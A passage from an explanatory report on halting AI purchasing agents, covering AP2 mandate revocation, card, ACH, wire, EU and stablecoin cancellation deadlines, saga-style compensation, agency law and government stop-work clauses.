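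Some mandates allow repeated payments, for example one a month up to twelve times, within a total budget. Such a mandate remains usable after a successful purchase, so the firm can't treat a receipt for the first payment as proof that the authority has run out. A payment mandate can also carry a future execution date, in which case the firm needs to look for a queued payment as well.

### The missing revocation step

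Neither version 0.2 of AP2 nor the Agent Authorization framework beneath it has a step for revoking a mandate, and none of the framework's four standard errors means that the user has withdrawn permission. AP2 advises shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates, but leaves management through separate approval screens outside its scope. If a user deletes a mandate in the agent's app, the merchant doesn't find out, and any surviving copy still works for whoever has the agent's key.

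AP2 allows credential providers, card networks and payment processors to invalidate tokens they have already issued, as a defence against an agent spending twice. This is the nearest thing to revocation in AP2, but the protocol does not require them to do it and defines no message a user could send to request it.

Version 0.2 also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so an orchestrator that passes a purchase to a subagent has no standard way to hand over part of its mandate or take it back. For now, a firm could ask a person to approve a separate mandate for each agent, tied to that agent's key, so that disabling one key leaves the others working.

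Google has donated the Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists revocation among the aims of its work on agents that sign in for their users, so a later version of the protocol may add revocation.

A developer could already add revocation to AP2 mandates. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a list that an issuer publishes with the current status of each token it has issued. The list supports the credential format that AP2 mandates use, so a mandate could point to its entry. But AP2's checks do not require a merchant or credential provider to look at the entry.

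Adding a new constraint would be safer. AP2 lets developers define their own constraints, and whoever checks a mandate must treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed. So a constraint that required a fresh status check would block purchases at merchants that didn't support it. But until support became common, the agent would have to get a person to approve most purchases.

Schrock (2026) writes in *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* that developers are defining signed authorisations for agents faster than ways to retract them. The draft proposes a signed revocation statement that a service can verify offline. This would help a merchant that couldn't reach the issuer, but the merchant would still have to receive the statement before accepting the mandate.

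### How other payment schemes withdraw permission

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a system, in private preview, in which the agent gives the seller a shared payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The agent can revoke the token at any time, which prevents the seller from creating a payment with it, and Stripe notifies both sides. The agent receives a separate notice when the seller has used a token. During a stop, the firm should check which notice arrived, because a used token means there is a payment to refund.

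Visa's scheme for agents has a cancel command. Under Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* (2025), written for a pilot, the agent registers an instruction that states what the customer wants to buy, a spending threshold and an expiry time. The agent receives an ID, which it can later use to update or cancel the instruction. An update could lower the spending threshold without ending the purchase. According to Cybersource, the cancel command is for a customer who abandons a purchase before the agent has used the payment credentials.

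A cancellation must also include information about the device and the result of an identity check. This makes malicious cancellation harder, but it also means that an emergency script with only the instruction ID would fail. Digital Transactions quotes a Visa spokesperson who promises consumers "the power to revoke access any time". That promise doesn't extend to purchases the agent has already paid for.

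PayPal's *Revocation* describes the same limit in an older product that wasn't designed for AI agents. One business can share a customer's stored payment method with another and later withdraw it. New charges then fail, but transactions already in progress go through. Withdrawing the payment method from one business leaves other businesses' copies active, so a firm that had shared a card with several booking companies would have to revoke each copy, or delete the card and choose the option that revokes them all.

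The payments company Dakota goes further by also cancelling a mandate's outstanding payments when the mandate is revoked (*Cancel a mandate (ALPHA)*). The request must come from a recognised signer other than the one the mandate binds, so a compromised agent can't cancel the mandate that limits it, but the firm needs a second signer on hand. Under Stripe's scheme the agent does the revoking, so a firm that has lost control of its agent needs another way into the agent's Stripe account.

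These schemes each keep their own records, so a merchant in one can't see when a consumer has withdrawn authority in another. EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services" in September, open for comment until the end of the month. It would let merchants, issuers and others consult a shared record of what a consumer has authorised, and is aimed at recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and events after a transaction. If participants had to consult the record before each payment, withdrawing authority there once could stop later payments everywhere.

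### Deadlines by payment type

Once a payment has started, the deadline for stopping it depends on the payment type. The table summarises the main rules, which for cards are those of the card networks. US bank debits and credits travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH) under the Nacha Operating Rules. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires and other business credit transfers.

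| Payment | Last moment to cancel | Who must agree afterwards | What remedy remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Before the merchant captures the money; the merchant has to reverse the authorisation | The merchant, or the card issuer if it accepts a dispute | A refund or a chargeback |
| ACH credit, which the payer sends | Before the payer's bank passes it to the ACH operator | The recipient's bank, except for a permitted reversal | A reversal for listed errors within five banking days, or a request for return |
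| ACH debit, which the supplier collects | While the payer's bank still has a reasonable opportunity to act; three business days ahead for a consumer's scheduled debit | The payer's bank for a timely return; for a late business return, the supplier's bank | Return of an unauthorised debit, or a refund |
| US wire transfer | Before the payer's bank accepts the order, normally by sending it on | Each bank that has accepted it; the recipient's bank may agree only in limited cases | A claim against the recipient |
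| US instant payment | Before the payer's bank submits it | The recipient's bank, usually with the recipient's consent | A request for return, or a claim against the recipient |
| EU credit transfer, including instant | Before the payer's bank receives the order; for a dated order, the end of the previous business day | The banks involved | A recall request, or a claim against the recipient |
| Stablecoin transfer | Before the blockchain executes it | The recipient | Voluntary repayment, or a legal claim |

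By the time a card authorisation appears on the account, the issuer has already promised to pay the merchant. Freezing the card blocks new authorisations but does not release existing ones. The merchant can release an authorisation by sending a reversal. If the merchant does nothing, the authorisation expires, typically after about a week for an online purchase and up to a month for hotels or car hire. Some merchants capture the payment late, so the firm should keep watching the account after the expiry date.

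After capture, the buyer can ask the merchant for a refund or ask the issuer to dispute the payment. The usual grounds include fraud, missing goods and a refund the merchant promised but didn't pay. A change of mind is not enough. The time limit is often 120 days. If an agent bought something after the firm had withdrawn the agent's authority, this could be difficult to prove. Under AP2, the parties can use mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but those would show a valid mandate, and the withdrawal would appear only in the firm's own records. The firm should therefore send the credential provider and the merchant a dated notice as soon as it orders a stop.

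Once a payer's bank has passed an ACH credit to the operator, the payer generally can't recall it. The payer's bank can reverse the credit to correct an error such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. It can't reverse a correct payment because the buyer is in a dispute with the supplier, though it can ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Even a proper reversal can fail if the recipient has emptied the account.

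A debit gives the payer more control because the supplier has to collect the money from the payer's bank, which can refuse. But for a business account, the bank normally has only until the second banking day after settlement to return an unauthorised debit, whereas consumers have about 60 days. A firm that lets suppliers collect money under an agent's authorisation needs someone to check its account every day, or it could easily miss the two-day deadline.

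### Cancelling a wire under US law

Section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets out the rules for cancelling a payment step by step. Suppose a firm instructs its bank to wire $20,000 to a supplier, then changes its mind.

First, the firm tells its bank to cancel, by telephone, electronically or in writing. If the firm and bank have agreed on a security procedure, the bank must verify the request through that procedure unless it agrees to cancel anyway. A firm that has just disabled every login its purchasing system uses may be unable to pass this check, so at least one person should have a separate way to authenticate a cancellation.

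The cancellation takes effect if the bank receives it in time to have "a reasonable opportunity to act" before accepting the order. The firm's bank normally accepts an order by carrying it out, which means sending its own order to the next bank. Clicking "cancel" one second before that is probably too late, because the bank needs time to respond.

Once the bank has accepted a payment order, the firm needs the bank's agreement to cancel it, unless the transfer system's rules make that agreement unnecessary. The bank must also cancel the order it sent to the next bank, and so on down the line. A cancel request passes through a chain of agents in a similar way, but for payments the law states exactly when each cancellation takes effect.

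If the supplier's bank has accepted the order, the payment can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or if a sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much, or paid someone not entitled to receive the money from the originator. Even then, the supplier's bank doesn't have to agree. If it does, it can try to recover the money from the supplier under the law on mistake and restitution. A firm that wired money to a fraudulent supplier could argue that the supplier wasn't entitled to it, but a fraudster can empty the account before that argument is settled.

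The attempt can also cost money. Unless an agreement or the system's rules provide otherwise, a firm whose bank agrees to try cancelling an accepted order has to cover the bank's resulting losses and expenses, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails. (An order that no bank ever accepts is cancelled by law after five business days.)

A bank may still treat an agent's payments as authorised after the firm has withdrawn the agent's authority internally. Under section 4A-202, a bank can generally treat an order as the customer's own if it passed a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank acted in good faith and followed the customer's instructions. The firm needs to tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's orders, because the bank can't be expected to know about a change in the firm's software.

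Instant payments leave hardly any time for the first step. The Federal Reserve's FedNow service and the privately run RTP network both settle in seconds, and neither lets a payer call back a completed payment. The payer's bank can send a request for return, which the recipient's bank can refuse. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses, but not larger firms, when fraudsters trick them into sending domestic instant payments. The reimbursement is usually capped at £85,000.

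### Revoking a payment order in the EU

Under Article 80 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payer generally can't revoke an order once the payer's bank has received it. For payments with an agreed future date and for direct debits, where the supplier collects the money, the payer has until the end of the business day before the agreed date.

The deadline for revoking a payment is earlier when it goes through a *payment initiation service*, a licensed company that sends the order to the payer's bank, because the payer can't revoke the order after consenting to its initiation by that company. If such a company runs a purchasing agent, someone could argue that the paying firm gave this consent when it signed an open mandate. The better reading is probably that consent becomes irrevocable only for a particular payment, because Article 64 separately lets a payer withdraw consent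 to a series of payments and makes later ones unauthorised. The directive was written before such mandates existed, so a careful firm would settle the point in its contract.

After the deadline, the payer can revoke a payment only if the relevant payment companies agree. The payee must also agree if the payment is a direct debit, or if the payer consented through a payment initiation service or through the payee. Consumers usually have eight weeks to claim back a direct debit in euros, but businesses that use the separate business-to-business scheme give up that right for debits they authorised.

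The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The Commission's proposal kept the basic structure of PSD2's revocation rules. The regulation has a long transition period, so PSD2 still governs these payments in December 2026.

A cancellation can take effect after it is requested, so a record needs both times. *Categorical Mandate Cancellation Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposes a receipt that records both times and whether the payer, the payee, a compliance check or an expiry date ended the mandate. The receipt would be useful evidence, but it does not make a bank or merchant refuse a payment. The draft expired on December 1. It also wrongly cites Article 64 for the direct-debit deadline, which is in Article 80.

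### Cancelling a signed stablecoin transfer

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. Its owner can sign an authorisation for a transfer and let someone else submit it to the blockchain, the shared record of who owns which tokens. The x402 protocol uses these authorisations for small online payments. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price. The agent then sends the server a signed authorisation, and a company called a facilitator usually checks it and submits the transfer.

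*EIP-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) defines the kind of authorisation that x402 commonly uses for USDC, a popular dollar stablecoin. The payer signs six main details:

$$(from,\ to,\ value,\ validAfter,\ validBefore,\ nonce)$$

The payment authorisation contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times for the transfer, and a random number, called a nonce, that identifies the authorisation. The token's program carries out an authorisation with a given nonce at most once, so submitting it again does not pay the recipient twice.

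Until someone uses the authorisation, the payer can sign a cancellation containing the same nonce. *EIP-3009* makes this feature optional, and USDC includes it. The cancellation takes effect only once it is on the blockchain, where the token's program marks the nonce as spent and refuses the transfer afterwards.

A cancellation stops a payment only if the blockchain processes the cancellation first. Suppose an agent signs a $50 payment, the firm orders a stop, and the facilitator submits the payment as the firm submits the cancellation. If the blockchain processes the payment first, the cancellation fails and the recipient has the $50. The order can depend on fees and on when each request reaches the computer that assembles the next block, so sending the cancellation first does not guarantee that it will be processed first.

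The agent's wallet may be unable to submit a cancellation because it can't pay the blockchain's fee. One attraction of these authorisations is that the facilitator pays the fee for the payment itself, so the wallet needs to hold only stablecoins. To cancel, the firm has to pay the fee from another wallet or find someone else to submit the request.

Many x402 authorisations expire after about a minute, so it is often simpler to stop the agent from signing more, wait for the latest one to expire, and then check which payments went through. Setting a short *validBefore* time in advance is more dependable than trying to cancel an authorisation before it is used. A firm with many outstanding authorisations could instead move all the tokens out of the wallet, because a transfer fails if the balance is too low. It must then leave the wallet empty until the last authorisation expires, or a top-up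 could let an old payment through.

The firm should check the blockchain's event record as well as the nonce, because USDC marks a nonce as "used" whether the payment went through or was cancelled. The event record shows which happened. If the payment went through, x402's basic payment scheme gives the payer no way to reverse it. USDC's issuer can freeze an address, but it is unlikely to do so over a business dispute alone, and a freeze does not return the tokens to the payer.

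### Sagas: undoing a purchase in stages

When cancellation is no longer possible, what remains is compensation, such as a refund or a return. Computer scientists have studied this problem since well before AI agents. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, considered long database jobs that would block other users if they locked all their data until the end. They proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions, $T_1$ to $T_n$, each of which finishes separately. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating transaction, $C_i$. The system guarantees that the job ends in one of two ways:

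$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \quad \text{or} \quad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

for some $j$ smaller than $n$. Either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the finished ones in reverse order.

When a firm buys a $3,000 projector, its software might set aside the budget ($T_1$), place a hold on the projector ($T_2$), book an installer ($T_3$) and pay the supplier ($T_4$). If someone orders a stop after $T_3$, the software cancels the installer ($C_3$), releases the projector ($C_2$) and frees the budget ($C_1$). It works backwards because freeing the budget first could let another agent spend money the firm still needs for the installer's cancellation fee.

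Like Temporal, the software has to record each step as it finishes. If it crashed after making the booking but before recording it, it would have to check with the installer to determine what to undo.

Compensation does not return everything to its earlier state, because each step takes effect immediately and others can see and act on the unfinished purchase. While the firm held the last projector, another customer may have gone elsewhere. The installer may have turned down other work, which is why there is a fee. Garcia-Molina and Salem require only that the compensation undo a step's meaning, such as by cancelling a seat reservation. It need not put every record back as it was.

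The payment goes last in the example because it may be the hardest step to undo. If the software paid first and then found no installer, the firm would depend on the supplier for a refund. With the payment last, if any earlier step fails, the software only has to release or cancel what it has already arranged. Steps that can safely be retried until they work, such as filing the invoice, can follow the payment.

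This order doesn't help if a purchase includes two irreversible payments, since only one of them can go last. An agent might pay for a non-refundable flight, for example, and then find that the non-refundable hotel it needs has sold out. It could avoid this by reserving both before paying for either, if the sellers allow it. Merchants can also use card authorisations to set aside the money for both payments and capture it only when both bookings are certain. This requires the merchants to agree to wait and the authorisations to last long enough.

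### When the refund fails

A compensating action can also fail. A supplier may have gone bankrupt or closed its refund window. A courier may lose the returned projector. The buyer may recover the price but not the delivery charge, or receive less in dollars because the exchange rate has changed. An agent that gets no reply to a refund request may submit it again, which carries the same risk of duplication that Li found for payments. The firm should give each refund its own idempotency key, and should not pursue a refund and a card dispute for the same money without telling both companies.

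Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that compensation might fail because of a software error, and suggested trying an alternative program or having a person intervene. For purchases, the record should keep showing "refund requested" until the money arrives, and a person should be responsible for cases that stay open too long. Marking the whole purchase as "rolled back" when the agent has only sent the request would be the same mistake as marking a task "cancelled" while it is still running.

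If the firm lets an agent keep the power to cancel orders and request refunds, that power needs limits too, because the agent could agree to a $900 cancellation fee on a $1,000 order.

In an early test of these ideas with AI agents, *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) added saga-style compensation, independent checks and a persistent record to a system of planning agents. On planning problems, such as arranging travel for a wedding, models working alone often broke constraints that depended on one another or failed to recover from disruptions. The full system kept its plans more consistent. The researchers added several features together, so the improvement can't be credited to compensation alone. The tests also didn't require any supplier to agree to a refund.

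*STRATUS* (2025) tested undo on a more practical problem, repairing faults in cloud software. Its agents check whether a repair has made the software worse and, if so, undo it before trying again. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. Undoing a change is easier there because the operator controls the software and can restore a previous setting. *Atomix* (2026), which delays tool actions where possible and compensates for those that have already taken effect, also improved task success when the researchers introduced faults. These experiments support building undo into agent software, but they don't measure how often merchants return money.

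### The $8,000 card payment and the $15,000 transfer

Item (c) in the invented example is an $8,000 card payment that the issuer has authorised but the merchant has not captured. At 10:00 the firm should ask the merchant to cancel the order and reverse the authorisation. It should also freeze the card or lower its limit so that the agent can't start another payment. If another department uses the same card, the firm would do better to block only this merchant or this agent's card number.

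If the merchant sends the reversal at 10:20 and the issuer confirms it, the $8,000 returns to the budget. If the merchant refuses, the firm should leave the money reserved and keep checking for a capture, because the issuer will normally have to honour a valid one. If the merchant captures the money, the firm can ask for a refund and then open a dispute if it has grounds. If the merchant is the suspected fraudster, the firm should warn the issuer immediately rather than wait for the merchant to cooperate.

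The $15,000 instant transfer in item (d), which the firm sent at 09:58, has almost certainly settled by 10:00. The firm should call its bank's fraud team and ask it to send a request for return while the money may still be in the supplier's account. The supplier's bank might hold the money while it investigates, but the firm has no right to insist on its return.

The firm should therefore record the $15,000 as spent and record any refund separately if it arrives. The firm could have reduced this loss with a rule requiring its agents to pay new suppliers by card and allowing instant transfers only to suppliers that a person has checked. Cards cost the merchant more, and some suppliers don't accept them for large orders, but the firm could at least have disputed a card payment.

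Reversing the card authorisation raises the unspent amount from $37,000 to $45,000. The remaining $15,000 has gone to the supplier. The firm can count on only $29,000 of the $45,000 until it confirms that the delivery agent's $16,000 token no longer works. It also has to deal with that agent's delivery booking, whose $400 cancellation fee is not yet included in these figures.

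## Stopping outside suppliers and subcontracted agents

The delivery agent in the invented example runs on another company's computers, so the firm can't end its process, empty its queue or add a check that its bookings must pass. The firm can ask the company to stop, withdraw access, withhold money, warn the businesses the agent deals with, or enforce a contract. Some of these measures work even if the delivery company ignores the firm.

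| Measure | Does it work without the provider's cooperation? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the provider to stop | No | The provider may refuse or respond too late |
| Withdraw access | Yes, for accounts and systems the firm controls; elsewhere, the service that accepts the token has to refuse it | Orders already placed continue |
| Withhold payment | Yes, until the money leaves the firm's control | The work may continue, and the firm may still owe the money |
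| Warn third parties | Yes, if the third parties act on the warning | The firm has to know who they are |
| Enforce the contract | Yes, through a court | Usually too slow to prevent the action |

Withholding payment may not stop an outside supplier. A delivery company that pays hauliers itself and bills the firm monthly can keep booking lorries after the firm has frozen every card. Warning suppliers takes less effort, and it also affects whether the firm has to honour orders that the agent places after the stop.

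### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of US agency law, which covers people and companies that act for others. Judges, practicing lawyers and academics write Restatements to summarize case law. Courts often follow them, although they aren't statutes.

An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act (section 2.01). The principal can end this authority at any time, even after promising not to, by telling the agent (section 3.10). The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The main exception is a power that someone holds as security, such as a lender's power to sell a borrower's goods if the borrower doesn't repay.

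Under section 3.09, authority also ends without a message when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. A delivery company that learns the police have arrested the supplier should therefore not wait for the firm to tell it to stop.

*Apparent authority* depends on what the other side reasonably believes. Suppose a stationer has filled forty orders from a company that buys office supplies for the firm, and the firm has paid for all of them. At 10:00 the firm tells the buying company to stop, but at 10:20 the buying company orders $600 of paper. It no longer has actual authority, but the stationer has no reason to know that. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the stationer can no longer reasonably believe that the buying company has actual authority. The firm will probably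 have to pay for the paper, though it probably wouldn't if it had emailed the stationer about the change at 10:05.

The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western US, states that an alleged agent's own acts can never create apparent agency alone. The person relying on it must show that the alleged principal caused them to believe the agent was acting for it, that they relied on that belief and were harmed as a result, and that their reliance was reasonable. A stranger's program therefore can't commit the firm just by claiming to buy on its behalf. But past payments, a listing on the firm's website or a key the firm has registered with a card network could all support a reasonable belief. During a stop, the firm should remove the listings and registrations, and write to every seller the agent has used recently.

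A firm can be liable for staying silent about an agent it never appointed. Under section 2.05 of the American Law Institute's text, a person who knows that others may act on the mistaken belief that someone is their agent, and doesn't take reasonable steps to tell them otherwise, can be liable to anyone who justifiably relied on that belief.

It is less clear whether publishing a revocation counts as telling a seller. A seller whose software checked the agent's token and found it revoked would struggle to show that it still believed the agent had authority. If the seller could have checked but didn't, a court would probably ask whether sellers in that trade normally check. The firm can avoid this argument by agreeing with sellers in advance that an order is binding only if the seller has just checked the token's status.

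The notice also has to reach whoever checks the mandates. AP2 lets any participant delegate its responsibilities, so a merchant's payment processor may be checking mandates on the merchant's behalf. It is safest to notify both the merchant and the processor.

### Instructing a subagent directly

Under section 3.15, a subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, but the subagent is also the principal's own agent and so has to follow the principal's lawful instructions (section 8.09). If the firm, as principal, can find the subagent, it can tell the subagent to stop without going through the company in the middle. The firm should do this quickly, because a subagent that hasn't heard that its authority was withdrawn may still reasonably believe it has that authority.

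Most companies at the end of a purchasing chain aren't subagents in this sense, though. A haulier normally sells transport on its own account and hasn't agreed to act for the buyer, so the firm can't give it orders as a principal. The right to cancel belongs to whoever made the booking.

In the earlier lorry example, the logistics agent never passed on the firm's cancellation, so the haulier's agent made the booking. The haulier did nothing wrong and will expect payment. If the logistics company made the request in the firm's name, the haulier can probably claim from the firm. If it used its own name and didn't mention the firm, the haulier can claim from the logistics company and perhaps from the firm. Either way, the firm has a good argument that the logistics company should bear the cost, because it had been told of the cancellation and still let the booking go ahead.

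An agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. If the firm's contract forbids subcontracting, the logistics company breaks it by using a subagent. But the ban may not protect the firm from a haulier who didn't know about it.

### Software isn't a legal agent

These rules apply to persons, which in law include companies. In a textbook on agency, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a computer program can't be an agent even when it acts as an intermediary. The American Law Institute's definition also requires the agent to agree to act, and the Institute's section on capacity refers to "any person".

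The first step is therefore to find the company behind each program. The authorisation review by Surapani and colleagues separates the agent from its operator, the organisation that configures the agent, supplies its credentials and takes operational responsibility for it. The firm's own orchestrator is legally a tool of the firm. The delivery agent is a tool of the delivery company, and that company can be the firm's legal agent. The firm should therefore send a notice of revocation to the company at the address in the contract. A message to the company's software may also reach the company, but relying on it could leave the firm arguing about that afterwards.

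US electronic-transactions law is similar. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person saw what they did. Its official commentary describes such programs as tools whose users are generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

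Neither act has a rule for withdrawing a program's authority. If the firm decides at 10:00 to stop its ordering program and the program sends an order at 10:03, the order still came from the firm's own system. The firm would have to show that the seller knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. The uniform act lets individuals escape some of their own mistakes when the other party's program gave them no chance to correct the error, but this probably wouldn't help a company whose agent ordered the wrong thing.

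Some scholars would apply agency law to the programs themselves. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue for treating programs as legal agents when they make contracts, so that limits on a program's authority would matter as limits on an employee's do. Scholz, in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), proposes treating algorithms that negotiate contracts as "constructive agents" of the companies using them. This approach suits a language model better than a vending machine, because a vending machine's owner knows in advance every contract it can make.

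Other scholars doubt that agency law can do so much. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), would judge the people and companies using AI by objective standards of behaviour, since the programs have no intentions. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as loyalty and discretion, but doubts its usual remedies will work on agents that operate very fast and in great numbers. A program can't lose its commission or pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit can affect its behaviour only through the company that runs it.

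A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting attributes a program's actions to the person using it. However, the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't have expected it. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it.

For someone ordering a stop, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the result under either approach is likely to depend heavily on what the seller knew, and a prompt warning changes what the seller knows.

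### When an order can still be withdrawn

An order is usually an offer to buy, which the buyer can withdraw until the seller accepts it. Under general US contract law, a withdrawal takes effect when it reaches the seller, but an acceptance often takes effect when the seller sends it. Suppose the buyer sends a withdrawal at 10:00:00 and it arrives at 10:00:03. If the seller's software sent an acceptance at 10:00:02, there is a contract, even though the buyer acted first. However, courts may treat two programs in a live connection like people on the telephone, in which case the acceptance would take effect only when it arrives. Under the UN convention that governs many international sales of goods, the buyer also cannot revoke an offer once the seller has sent an acceptance.

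Under section 2-206 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can normally accept an order for prompt shipment by shipping the goods, without replying. The firm therefore shouldn't treat an unanswered order as harmless. It also shouldn't let its agents promise to hold an offer open, because under section 2-205 a merchant's signed promise to do so can be binding for up to three months, even if the seller paid nothing for it.

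Under AP2, the offer could be either the checkout that the merchant signs or the mandate that the agent signs for that checkout. If the checkout is the offer, the agent accepts it by sending the mandate, which leaves the firm no time to withdraw. If the mandate is the offer, the firm can withdraw until the merchant accepts it. AP2 does not cover the details of the commerce protocol, so the merchant's terms should settle which document is the offer. Many online sellers' terms delay acceptance until the goods ship, which gives the buyer more time to withdraw.

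After acceptance, cancelling is a breach unless the contract or the law gives the buyer a right to cancel. A buyer in breach usually owes less than the full price. If the firm cancels an order for $2,000 of standard desks and the seller resells them for $1,900, the firm might owe $100 plus the seller's expenses, or the seller's lost profit if the seller could have supplied both customers. If the desks were made to the firm's own design, the seller may find no other buyer and claim the whole $2,000.

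If a contract allows cancellation for a fee, a buyer that cancels owes the fee but hasn't breached the contract. EU consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, but EU law doesn't give businesses this right. The consumer right also doesn't cover contracts to transport goods on a specific date.

If the firm suspects fraud in a US purchase of goods and has reasonable grounds for doubt, section 2-609 of the Code also lets it demand, in writing, adequate assurance that the seller will perform. Until the assurance arrives, the firm can suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, but it must still pay for anything it has already received. If the seller gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time of at most 30 days, the firm can treat the contract as broken. Demanding assurance is a safer first step than cancelling outright,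 because the suspicion may be wrong.

### Stop-work orders and terminations in US government contracts

US federal agencies buy through long chains of contractors, and they have standard contract clauses for halting the work either temporarily or permanently.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Stop-Work Order* (1989) clause (52.242-15) lets the government order a contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days. The contractor must comply immediately and take reasonable steps to keep costs down. Before the period ends, the government must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If it lets the order expire, the contractor has to resume. The contractor can claim more time or money for the interruption.

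Restarting work automatically when a hold expires makes sense for a shipyard, where idle workers are expensive, but could be dangerous for purchasing agents. If the person who froze a suspicious payment is on leave when the freeze expires, the payment goes through. A held payment or new order should therefore be cancelled when the hold expires, unless someone has released it.

The stop-work clause doesn't mention subcontractors, but the accompanying guidance, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work*, advises the government to describe the suspended work and include instructions on further orders and any subcontracts. Under this guidance, officials should also discuss the order with the contractor soon after issuing it and change it if necessary. They shouldn't use a stop-work order once they have decided to terminate the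 contract.

Termination has stricter rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's clause 52.249-2, *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), lets the government end all or part of a contract when that is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor must then stop the terminated work, place no further subcontracts for it and terminate the existing ones, regardless of any delay in working out what the government owes. This rule is worth copying for agents, because a provider that could wait for agreement on a cancellation fee could keep buying during the negotiation.

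The government can also direct the contractor to hand over its rights under the terminated subcontracts and then settle with the subcontractors itself. A similar right would let a firm cancel a lorry without waiting for an uncooperative delivery company to act.

In return, the government pays the contractor's costs for the terminated work, the cost of settling with subcontractors, and a reasonable profit on the work already done. It doesn't pay the profit the contractor expected on the rest. The total, excluding the costs of the settlement process, can't exceed the contract price. The contractor must keep its records for three years after the final settlement.

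The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) has a blunter version for commercial contracts that pay by the hour: the contractor must "immediately cause any and all of its suppliers and subcontractors to cease work". This makes the contractor responsible for ensuring that work stops. If the contractor only had to forward the message, the government would bear the risk that someone further down ignored it. Before email, federal officials could send termination notices by telegram, and the suggested wording included an instruction for contractors to telegraph similar instructions to all their suppliers.

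Private companies use similar language. A purchase order in Law Insider's *Common use of STOP WORK Clause in Contracts* gives the buyer the same 90-day power to stop a seller's work.

The numbers and wording above come from the version of the regulation in force from March 2026, which the government is now rewriting. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that by September the government had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings and nearly all agencies had adopted interim versions of the rules. In November an official said the overhaul was still under way, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

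The proposed changes to termination rules mostly concern what happens after the work stops. According to Mondaq's *Unpacking FAR Case 2026-007* (2026), the proposal keeps the government's right to terminate and the principle of fair compensation, but cuts the time for submitting a settlement claim from one year to 90 days. Contractors would have 60 days instead of 120 to list their leftover inventory. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a contractor who misses the claim deadline loses the right to appeal the government's decision on what to pay. A private contract that borrows a clause should include its text, because its number could refer to different terms next year.

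### EU rules on subcontracted technology services

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms, includes rules on their outside technology suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) adds detail on subcontracting for services that support critical or important functions. It took effect on July 22, 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025) reports.

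These rules focus on knowing who is in the chain. A financial firm should identify the whole chain of subcontractors behind a critical service and give particular attention to those whose failure would disrupt it. Its managers remain responsible for the risks even when other companies do the work. The provider must announce new subcontractors and material changes early enough for the firm to assess them. If the risk is too high, the firm should have the right to terminate the contract.

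The final version is less demanding than the draft. Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published* explains that the Commission rejected a draft article on monitoring subcontractors because it exceeded the regulators' powers under DORA. With that article removed, Article 5 now covers material changes and Article 6 covers termination, so older commentary on "Article 5" may refer to the rejected article.

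DORA wouldn't help the firm in the example directly, because the firm isn't a financial company and a haulier isn't a technology provider. It could apply to a payment company that relies on an outside agent service for an important function. Even then, terminating the contract wouldn't stop a payment due in five minutes. The rules are more useful for making sure in advance that the payment company knows whom to call if something goes wrong.

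Advance notice also works only if subcontractors change slowly. A delivery agent may choose a new haulier in seconds, and a client can't review each choice weeks ahead. The client could instead approve a list of hauliers, or set conditions that every new haulier must meet.

### Contract terms for agent services

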